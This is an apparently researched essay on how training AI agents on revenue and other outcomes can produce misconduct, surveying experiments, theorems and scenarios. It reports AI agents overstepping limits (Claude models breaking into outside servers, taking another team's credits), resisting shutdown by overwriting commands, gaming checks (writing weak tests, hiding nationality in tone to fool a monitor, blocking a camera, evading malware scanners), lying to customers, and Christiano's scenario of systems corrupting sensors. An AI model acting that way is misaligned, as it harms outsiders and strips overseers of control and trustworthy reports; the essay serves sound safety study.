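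Some of this conduct may depend on the models knowing that the people are simulated. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the paper about the test and assumed that customers' complaints were exam questions. The prompts can also add pressure. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's role in testing Claude, quotes an Arena prompt that threatened to shut down less profitable agents.

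Andon Labs has begun a test that should be more informative, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent real businesses and compete for actual profit. By early December 2026, the businesses shown at the top of its page had made at most four sales each, and all were losing money. With so few sales, the agents have had little chance to harm many customers, so it is too early to compare their conduct with that of the agents in the simulation.

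### Burdens on real websites

Agents have already misused outsiders' websites while working on tasks unrelated to profit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

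Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. But even a harmless intrusion can take up the time of the site's staff, who may have to find out what happened and whether anything is damaged. A score for completing the task would not include that time. If the model got the data it was looking for by ignoring the restriction, its score could even be higher as a result.

More is known about the earlier, more serious incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic judged these actions misaligned, but found that the models were always trying to solve the exercises it had set them. When Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it recognized a greater chance of real harm. This weakens the hope that a model will behave well once it knows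 that the people affected are real. Models can also exploit mistakes in a test's setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal tests found several such mistakes, though none led to a break-in outside the test environment.

The October cases were much milder and may have had different causes. They are evidence that an agent pursuing a task can burden outsiders, but they don't establish that training on outcomes was the cause.

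### Putting a price on the harm

The most direct remedy is to subtract third parties' losses from the reward. In the mailing example, the company would subtract 5 cents for each stranger, turning a reward of $10 into −$40. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because any figure above 1 cent per stranger makes the mailing score worse than sending nothing.

To count a harm in the metric, a company has to know that the harm exists and choose a value for it. That value can be hard to choose because the harm may depend partly on what other companies do. One unwanted email takes a stranger ten seconds to delete, but if the agents of a hundred companies each send her one a day, she spends about 17 minutes a day deleting them. A guardrail metric would have the same difficulty, since the company would need to measure strangers' losses before it could limit them. The company also has little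 reason to look for losses that fall on other people.

*Liability* gives the company a reason to avoid harm by making it pay for the harm it causes. The average payment is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the damages. If one mailing in ten led to a payment for the full $50 of harm, the average would be $5, and the mailing would still be profitable. At that probability, damages would have to exceed $100 to make the mailing unprofitable, and reach $500 for the average payment to equal the harm. Few strangers would sue over 5 cents, so the real probability could be far below one in ten unless they could sue as a group.

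Liability is also slow, because courts may take years to decide a case. For it to affect training, the company's lawyers would have to estimate the damages a court is likely to award and subtract them from today's reward.

The law may not cover this harm at all, because antitrust law deals mainly with agreements between competitors, and the pricing algorithms in these experiments made none. Fish and colleagues call this the most challenging form of algorithmic collusion to regulate. They quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a company may not know how to comply, since two innocent-looking instructions led to quite different prices.

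### Complaints and outside audits

Complaint channels can reveal harms that a company didn't think to measure, such as a blind person's difficulty with an agent that sends prices as pictures. These channels work poorly when each person's loss is small or hard to see. For example, a driver who pays 2 cents more per liter of fuel because of pricing software doesn't know what the price would have been without it.

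Someone also has to decide which complaints have merit. In the vending game that Сизов describes, Sol undercut Opus, and Opus responded by lowering its own price to $2.14. Sol then complained to "management" and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus. Management gave its standard reply that it had received the report and might or might not act, and it never intervened. Automatically penalizing the target of each complaint would have been worse than doing nothing in this case, because it would have punished a seller for cutting its price.

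Outside auditors can find harms that the victims haven't noticed. Andon Labs found the false quotes by reading the models' emails and reasoning; the bank balances would not have revealed them. It still had to decide what counted as a lie. Because models often misremember prices, it counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number. A looser definition would have counted more statements as lies and might have changed the ranking of the models.

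*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a proposal to require certification before reasoning agents make market decisions. An auditor could test a pricing agent much as Fish and colleagues did, by running it in a simulated market and changing one thing at a time. In a simulation, the auditor can calculate the competitive price and measure how far the agent's price exceeds it. At a real petrol station, the auditor would have to estimate the competitive price from uncertain data and decide how much more a seller may charge before failing the test.

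## Influence-seeking by agents rewarded on revenue or growth

*Influence-seeking* is behavior that increases an agent's resources, reach or power over others because these help it earn reward. An agent rewarded on revenue may learn to make customers dependent on a product so that they can't easily leave. For example, a business that keeps ten years of invoices in a program that can't export them would find it hard to switch, so the seller can count on its payments for a long time. A bigger budget or wider access to a company's systems could also help the agent earn reward.

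An agent might also have influence as a goal in itself, and score well in order to stay in use. Crediting agents only for quick results can remove the incentive to build up resources for later sales, but it may have no effect on an agent that already has influence as a goal.

### Losing a week's revenue to earn more later

Suppose a software company's agent earns 1 unit of revenue in a week that it spends serving customers. It could instead spend the week moving their records into a format that only the company's software can read. That week earns nothing, but every later week earns 0.1 more because fewer customers can leave. If training multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for each week of delay, locking customers in pays when

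0.1(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.1γ / (1 − γ) > 1

This requires γ to be above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Without discounting, the agent recovers the lost unit after ten later weeks, so the lock-in increases its total reward only if training counts more than ten of them.

| Discount factor per week | Value now of 0.1 extra in every later week |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 |

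The Lyft study of coupons used a weekly discount factor of 0.9, which would be slightly too low for the agent to gain from the lock-in. At 0.92, the lock-in would be worth 1.15 and the agent would gain from it. A small change to one training setting can therefore reverse what the agent learns.

A long horizon also favors honest investments. If a week of teaching customers to use the software raised later revenue by 0.12 a week, teaching would beat the lock-in at every discount factor above zero. An agent that ignored the future would make neither investment. Payments from trapped customers and satisfied ones count equally as revenue, so the agent will choose whichever investment brings in more.

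Training can reinforce only behavior the agent tries. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models on profit in a simulated market with two sellers. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. In one run against a rival that kept undercutting it, a model that got credit only for the current period's profit ended at 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, which also gave it credit for later profit, it ended at 1.16. The model given credit for later profit had learned to match its rival's price cuts. In four of nine runs, it matched them firmly enough that a seller lost money by cutting its price 10%.

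A full price war would have deterred the rival and been profitable, but no model learned to wage one because the models rarely tried it. Models that trained against copies of themselves settled near the competitive price with either discount factor. A long horizon therefore made some control over a competitor profitable, but whether the models learned it depended on their opponents and on which strategies they tended to try. A larger model trained on thousands of accounts of business strategy might try lock-in much sooner.

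*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an older example from a game of hide-and-seek. The agents scored only for hiding or finding each other, but hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers, because controlling the blocks helped them hide.

### Scoring well in order to gain influence

In these cases the agent acquires resources because they raise its score. Part II of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes the reverse, where a policy scores well in order to gain influence. Machine learning searches through a huge number of possible policies and keeps those that perform well. Some policies might pursue influence as an end in itself, and those that understand their situation will perform well because good performance gets them deployed and trusted.

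Two sales agents could renew the same contracts honestly throughout training for different reasons. One is trying to serve the company, while the other wants control of as many accounts as possible and expects the company to withdraw it if it cheats. Both bring in the same revenue and get the same reward, so training on revenue does not favor the agent that is trying to serve the company.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce the second kind of agent. He worries mainly because many different goals could lead an agent to seek influence, while far fewer match what its developers intended. He is somewhat reassured because training modifies successful policies gradually, so an agent might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But he expects agents to reach that level eventually. If an agent's idea of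 its task is still slightly wrong then, a little more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a better understanding of the task would. He thinks it "very plausible" that training would produce influence-seeking by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would do so almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Such behavior could be hard to remove. If a company gives more responsibility to agents that seem straightforward, an agent seeking influence does best by seeming straightforward. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to be useful and well behaved for a long time. The danger would come, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, because the systems would then gain less from cooperating. He argues for this but offers no measurements.

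*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* develops the same reasoning in more detail. It describes three kinds of agent that could all get the highest possible score:

- a *fitness-seeker*, which wants reward or continued deployment
- a *schemer*, which wants something that deployment would let it achieve
- a *kludge*, which has a collection of narrower motives that together happen to score well

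Schemers and fitness-seekers score equally well, so other features of training would decide which of them appears. A schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its distant goal, and training may favor agents that skip this step. But far more possible goals would make an agent a schemer than a fitness-seeker. A commenter on the post objects that counting goals this way is worthless without an account of which goals neural networks tend to form. The objection seems right, and it also weakens Christiano's reason for fear.

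Developers can test an agent by offering it a high reward for doing something harmful, which should expose an agent that cares only about reward. A schemer that wants to be deployed would turn the offer down and pass the test. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post, concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an agent's motives might change when it reflects on them.

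The best evidence so far is for fitness-seeking, such as o3's growing preference for its grader over human instructions. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current models' misbehavior increasingly resembles this pattern and that fitness-seekers are in many ways safer than schemers, though it describes its analysis as speculative. No test described here has caught an agent that earned revenue faithfully because it wanted power later. If the argument is right, such an agent would be hard to catch, so finding none is weak reassurance, but it isn't evidence that such agents exist.

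### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that people often cite in support of these fears. It concerns *Markov decision processes*, simplified worlds in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3.

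In a small example of the theorem, an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time can shut down permanently or stay on and settle in one of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabeled, and neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes worth choosing. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make the larger set optimal as make the smaller set optimal. Another version holds at every discount factor but needs a stricter symmetry.

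The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe a finite world and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Later work relaxes the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many decision procedures that a change of goal can redirect toward different outcomes, including some that learn from experience. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that first faces the possibility of shutdown after training. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit leaves its training rewards unchanged, so training can't determine which of the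 two the agent prefers. If the discount factor is high enough, the agent is then more likely to avoid shutdown than not. This result still depends on assumptions about how trained agents generalize, but it addresses the complaint that the theorem covers only perfect optimizers.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorem counts rearrangements of an agent's goals, while the agent pursues only the goals it has. What most rearrangements favor is therefore little evidence of what the agent will do. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either developers can make agents safe by adding such states, or counting states is a poor guide to behavior. Thorstad also stresses that the theorem's conclusion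 falls far short of showing that agents would cause a catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things as well.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the idea often fails to predict behavior because many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. The idea would predict behavior better for agents with a chance of near-absolute power.

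The theorem adds little to the lock-in calculation for an agent rewarded on revenue. The agent's reward is known, so we can tell that a captive customer is worth money without averaging over all possible goals. The theorem is more relevant to Christiano's argument, where the agent's goal is unknown, and Thorstad's objection to the counting matters most there.

### What agents have done in tests

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023 was an early attempt to measure influence-seeking in AI agents. It placed agents in text adventure games, tracked how often they sought power or harmed others, and found some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically. The agents were far weaker than today's, and the games were fictional stories, in which ruthless choices often advance the plot.

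*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven ordinary office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of money, and the agent could either request more or take credits from another team without approval. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, so their rate was about 17%, while the other eight models averaged about 2%. Blocking the official route raised the overall rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

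In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had models administer a Linux system and looked for behavior such as acquiring resources or preserving themselves. After correcting for errors by the judging model, they estimated rates of 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking every time models were explicitly told to seek power, so the low rates don't seem to come from an insensitive test. Azarm and Wei found that gaming the task's specification was a more pronounced problem.

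Tests of resistance to shutdown have given more alarming results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, describes a test in which models solving mathematics problems were told to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit orders not to. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that later analysis traced much of this behavior to ambiguous instructions.

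Most of these tasks are short, and a lock-in strategy might take months to increase revenue. The vending machine simulation lasts a year, but Andon Labs did not train the models on its profits. These tests show that current models sometimes acquire resources or evade controls to finish a task, but they can't show whether training on revenue would make this more common. The claim that it would is an inference from the arithmetic and from small experiments like Tran and Yu's.

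### Do short episodes prevent it?

The main reply to these worries is that training credits an agent only for what happens within an episode, and most episodes are short. Cursor's agent learns mostly from reactions that arrive within an hour. If it made a programmer dependent on Cursor in a way that benefited Cursor only a year later, the reward would never reflect that benefit. This is a strong reply to the lock-in argument for agents like Cursor's.

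The protection a short horizon gives gets weaker as companies measure the long-term outcomes they care about. In the lock-in example, extending an undiscounted attribution window from eight later weeks to twenty turns a loss of 0.2 into a gain of 1. A retention reward can reinforce long-term effects even if each episode is a single reply. Suppose a customer asks how to export her data. Clear instructions leave a 60% chance that she is still subscribed in a year, and vague ones leave a 70% chance. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each customer who stays learns to be vague. It doesn't need to plan or to have a discount factor above zero, because the reward for the reply already depends on whether she is subscribed a year later. Rewarding retention predicted from early behavior has the same effect if the prediction captures the difference between the two replies.

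Repeated retraining can also extend the horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the population their future data comes from. In their simplest reinforcement learning test, an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but makes the next round worth 1 less. An agent that ignores the future should defect, and agents that trained alone with a discount factor of zero nearly always did.

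The researchers then trained groups of agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The discount factor was still zero, but many agents now cooperated. Agents that had cooperated earlier were benefiting from those moves, so they scored higher and were copied. A company that compares several versions of its agent and keeps the one with the highest revenue could accidentally favor agents that benefit from their earlier actions in the same way. A version that trapped customers last month looks better this month, even if its training never credited it for results more than a day later.

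Influence-seeking can arise without selection. In three of five runs, a simple learning algorithm with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80–90% of the time without any copying. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it credited the current move with a payoff that the earlier one had caused. A company could make the same mistake if it retrains its agent on renewals from customers whom an older version locked in.

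Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that scored points for predicting clicks. Users became more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and those who disliked its choices used it less. Selecting among 20 recommenders made their predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Selection increased the changes only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, it shows that selection can strengthen them but doesn't measure how strong they are on real platforms.

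As a remedy, the researchers rotated agents among copies of the environment, so that each agent inherited the results of another's actions. This worked well in the small tests but failed in the news simulation. A company could rotate versions of its agent among groups of customers before comparing them, but the failure in the news simulation gives little reason to rely on this.

Short episodes also offer little protection against the influence-seeking agent that Christiano describes, which scores well in each episode in order to remain in use. An agent can have this goal even if its reward never depends on results after the episode ends.

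### Leaving the long run to an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the training horizon short on purpose. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, replaces future rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful an action will be later. At each step the two methods maximize

ordinary reinforcement learning: r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(the step after) + …

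MONA: r(now) + approval(now)

The overseer gives her approval without seeing the action's results. In the lock-in example, suppose she expects teaching customers to be worth 1.5 in the long run and sees no good reason to change the format of their records. Teaching then scores 0 + 1.5, while a week of serving customers earns 1 and the lock-in scores 0 + 0, so the agent learns to teach. Revenue from trapped customers would never count toward the reward for the step that trapped them.

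Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on three artificial tasks.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write tests so simple that bad code passes | Write better tests, and code that worked more often |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decide without using nationality |
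| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

In the loan task, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched her cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and both the ordinarily trained agent and the MONA agent learned to avoid the penalty. But the ordinarily trained agent described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that difference in tone to decide. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, its accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

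These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, although the two tasks with language models had only two steps each. For the programming task, the researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring for misbehavior is still the better first step. To show why monitoring might later fail, they imagine an agent trained for profit that discovers ransomware. A scanner would probably catch the malicious code it sends. If developers then penalized the agent for each scanner alert, ordinary training could teach it to compress the code to avoid detection. MONA would give the agent no incentive to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look useful to the overseer.

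The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, and the agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues therefore criticize hindsight ratings like those from the simulated television shop, because they also reward any long plan that produces good-looking results.

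MONA therefore gives up much of the benefit of training on outcomes. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Silver and Sutton want to remove this limit that human judgment places on what agents can learn. A company can recover some of the lost ability by lengthening the horizon a few steps, but in the camera task longer horizons also made cheating more likely.

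An agent trained this way can also still flatter or mislead within a single step, and *The behavioral selection model* points out that judging steps instead of outcomes doesn't make a schemer score any worse. A plan the overseer approves may still be bad for customers. If she works for the software company and is judged on its revenue, she may fully understand the lock-in and approve it anyway.

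## The argument that measured success leads to gradual loss of control

An agent's mistakes matter less if people can notice and correct them, but many of those people are also judged on metrics. An overseer might approve the lock-in, for example, because her employer judges her on revenue. Part I of *What failure looks like*, "You get what you measure", argues that a society run this way could gradually lose control of its direction, even if none of its AI systems seeks power.

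Christiano's argument has five main premises:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and poorly for other goals.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can try far more strategies than people can.
3. Under that much optimization, proxies such as profit come apart from the value they stood for.
4. People repair the proxies at first, but the repairs eventually become too complex for human reasoning and have to rely on trial and error too, again aimed at something measurable.
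5. Anyone who stops falls behind economically and militarily.

If all five hold, what people want for the future will have less and less effect on what happens. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really would get richer for a while and experts would disagree about whether the situation was good.

### Persuading Bob

In Christiano's first example, someone who wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts his behavior and search for whatever would change his vote. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. The results may take decades to appear, and Bob can't compare them with a world in which he voted differently, so the adviser has to understand why the advice is good.

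Agents trained on outcomes closely fit this description. A campaign could train an agent on pledges to vote for Alice, much as Meta trained its ad writer on clicks. Companies already favor quick measures over slow ones such as retention.

Goals that are hard to measure now may not stay that way. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann points out that human organizations already chase what is easy to measure, and asks why AI should make this worse. He thinks AI's difficulty with harder-to-measure goals is a limit of current methods. Christiano agrees that it isn't a necessary feature of AI, and says he was describing what seemed most likely to go wrong. Jan Kulveit suggests that human values may be combinations of measurable goals and complex models of the world, so proxies could capture more of them than Christiano fears.

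The experiments with forecasting and hindsight ratings support this more hopeful view, but in both cases someone could eventually establish the truth, whereas nobody will ever have a comparable record of whether Bob voted wisely.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

AI systems can already out-persuade skilled people in typed conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

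In the team's experiments on political attitudes, AI also beat elite debaters, apparently by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When its replies were limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. These findings support the contrast between persuading Bob and informing him, because a campaign that measured only how many minds it changed would have little reason to check its agent's facts.

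Persuading people who haven't agreed to a debate is much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to versions of a chatbot they had already used for a month. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

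The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate has a 95% range of −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. The covert arguments did slightly shift a more sensitive index of three questions, by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert chatbot's users had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert chatbot's users still never saw a mention. This low exposure explains only part of the difference between the effects of the covert chatbot and the open conversation. If the arguments affected only the 60% who saw them, the average effect on those people was 0.034/0.6, or about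 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

The timing of the measurements also favored the open conversation, because persuasion fades. People answered questions immediately after the open conversation, when some of the covert arguments were weeks old. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

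Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which regulators could control more easily and customers would be more likely to resent. This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot could quietly change a whole population's politics. It is less reassuring about sales agents, because a shopper who contacts one has already raised the subject, and the sale counts even if her enthusiasm fades within a month. Neither team trained its AI on whether people changed their minds, so the results also don't show how much more persuasive it could become through trial and error.

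### Profit and reported crime

Christiano expects that companies will at first deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, and that profit will eventually come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. There is evidence for the start of this path. Bing's revenue rose when a bug made its results worse, and pricing algorithms rewarded for profit learned to keep prices high. But the claim that profit will come mostly from such behavior is much stronger, and courts, competitors and customers who leave all limit how much a company can earn by harming people. For Christiano's prediction to come true, agents would have to weaken those limits as well as exploit the metric.

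In another of his examples, law enforcement systems reduce complaints and make people feel safe by hiding failures and intimidating citizens. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) offers CompStat as a human precedent. American police departments use this system to track crime and police activity, and it influences officers' pay and promotion. In one year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

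Clarke thinks CompStat may have done more harm than good, because police also left crimes unrecorded and targeted people unjustly. Even so, a 40% fall would be a large improvement. Clarke's other example, the pressure on academics to publish, does some damage but may still be better than the alternatives. A proxy can therefore diverge widely from its goal and still be useful. In a comment on Clarke's post, Rohin Shah adds that an algorithm with a known bias may still be better than the people it replaces, if they are biased too and the algorithm reduces crime at lower cost.

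### Ever better sensors

So far, companies have found remedies for many of the failures of outcome-based training. Cursor changed its reward, for example, and YouTube began asking viewers what they valued. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a scenario in which such remedies work for years and then fail.

In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and armies in ways that people can judge only by results. Early on, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city and corrupt the communications from it so everything looks fine.

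People respond sensibly by penalizing the adviser when a fraud comes to light, training on corrected audits, and watching the city by satellite. The systems learn to treat early figures as clues to the real goal, which now includes making sure nothing looks suspicious a year later. People then audit the auditors and add more cameras, but eventually machines design and build most of the sensors too.

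By then, people can't tell real warnings from invented ones. An auditor trained to be skeptical always reports a problem it can't explain, while other auditors report none. Eventually the systems break into the sensors, replace the incoming data with perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. People get no earlier warning from a smaller disaster, because the systems would have predicted and prevented any disaster the sensors could detect.

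The 2021 story gives another reason to doubt that better measurement will be enough. The repairs in the story resemble the delayed surveys and independent audits that a help desk could use to catch false closures. Training on such checks can teach a system only about problems that existing instruments can detect. People have to think of the other problems themselves, and in the story they do this far too slowly to keep up with the machines.

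Christiano says that in this story the technical problem is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. No experiment has come close to showing the final step. Coding agents have weakened the monitoring of their own work, but the agents in the story would have to defeat thousands of separate checks without setting off an alarm.

Shah expects people to solve even the problem in Part I by default, because they could use more capable AI to strengthen their own reasoning. An engineer who can't understand a factory's design might manage it with a good AI tutor. Christiano's 2021 story includes such tutors, but in it people's understanding improves much more slowly than the automated economy changes. The outcome may also depend on how developers reward the tutors. In one of his original contrasts, Christiano distinguishes reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty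 from increasing her knowledge, and a tutor trained on thumbs-up ratings could learn to reduce the feeling. A tutor trained on how well students solve new problems a month later would be much more likely to strengthen their reasoning as Shah hopes.

Carl Shulman, also commenting on *What failure looks like*, doubts that a society would stay partly in control for long. He argues that if its AI systems were fairly trustworthy, people would use them to build better ones and to undo damage from things like feeds that maximize clicks. If people could no longer reverse such damage, they would soon lose nearly all control. Another commenter replies that partly trustworthy systems might pursue the wrong goal when people ask them to fix the problem.

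Christiano accepts that the middle stage could be short, perhaps about a year, and that his original description is misleading on this point. He focused on that stage because he thinks it is the last chance to prevent the outcome. If Shulman is right, a slow decline over generations is unlikely, and people would have little time to correct a bad metric.

### Competition without a culprit

A company that saw the danger could switch its agents off, but its competitors might not. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes companies that automate their management and trade more and more with one another. This *production web* sells people plenty of cheap goods, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether it serves humanity or only keeps people content. Regulators struggle to show harm because consumers seem to be doing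 well. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch tells several versions of the story, which differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks fall behind or automate. All the versions end the same way because competition favors whoever automates more at each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

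In Critch's production web story, correcting one company's agents may not help, because the other companies would carry on and take its business. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as improving the agents. For example, a rule that bound every company would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. In one version of the story, however, countries with strict rules loosen them because their neighbors' economies are booming.

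The strength of this pressure depends on how much human control slows a company's growth. Suppose a fully automated company grows by 20% a year. If a competitor that starts at the same size consults its board on major decisions and grows by 19%, it will be 8% smaller after ten years, which it could easily survive. If consulting the board cuts its growth to 10%, it will be 58% smaller, and investors may well have left.

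The story also doesn't fully explain why a company's software would keep draining the reservoirs once its owners ran short of water. Software that really served the owners would stop. Either the software has goals the owners don't share, or the owners have stopped checking on it to keep up with competitors. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training, so competition alone doesn't produce the disaster.

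Clarke asks why people wouldn't reverse course in time, which Christiano's original argument leaves unclear. Besides competition, Clarke gives four possible reasons:

- Influential people profit from the systems and lobby against limits.
- The figures look good, so people honestly disagree about whether there is a problem.
- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people lose the skills they would need to replace them.
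- The systems resist, because switching them off would lower their scores.

Clarke sees a close parallel in the British colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land for guns and tools, and each had good reason to, because the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns. Trade made the Māori richer at first. By 1872, however, the British had substantial influence over the country's future and had turned to confiscation and war. Shah thinks the comparison fits surprisingly well, and considers dependence and resistance the most important of Clarke's reasons. But the British arrived with their own interests and army. An agent trained to sell software might have neither, so the comparison fits best if agents also seek influence.

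Clarke leaves open how bad the result would be. The possibilities range from human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people corrected the proxies along the way and the proxies captured most of what people value.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds a cause of lost control that could operate even without badly chosen metrics. People influence institutions partly by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also tend to serve people because they can't function without them. For example, a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence can weaken in the economy, culture and the state at the same time.

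This would also change what revenue measures. A company's revenue is some evidence of people's welfare because people pay it, directly or indirectly. If most of the company's customers were other companies' agents, an agent trained on revenue would learn to satisfy those agents, and revenue could rise without anyone being better off.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account feedback only makes things worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening, organize and resist, so a trend can stall or reverse. The history of outcome metrics gives this objection some support. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but Facebook refused to make a wider fix to its feed if it would materially reduce engagement.

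The objection applies less to Christiano, who imagines popular movements for reform but expects them to be poorly directed. Opposition isn't necessarily a safeguard either. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

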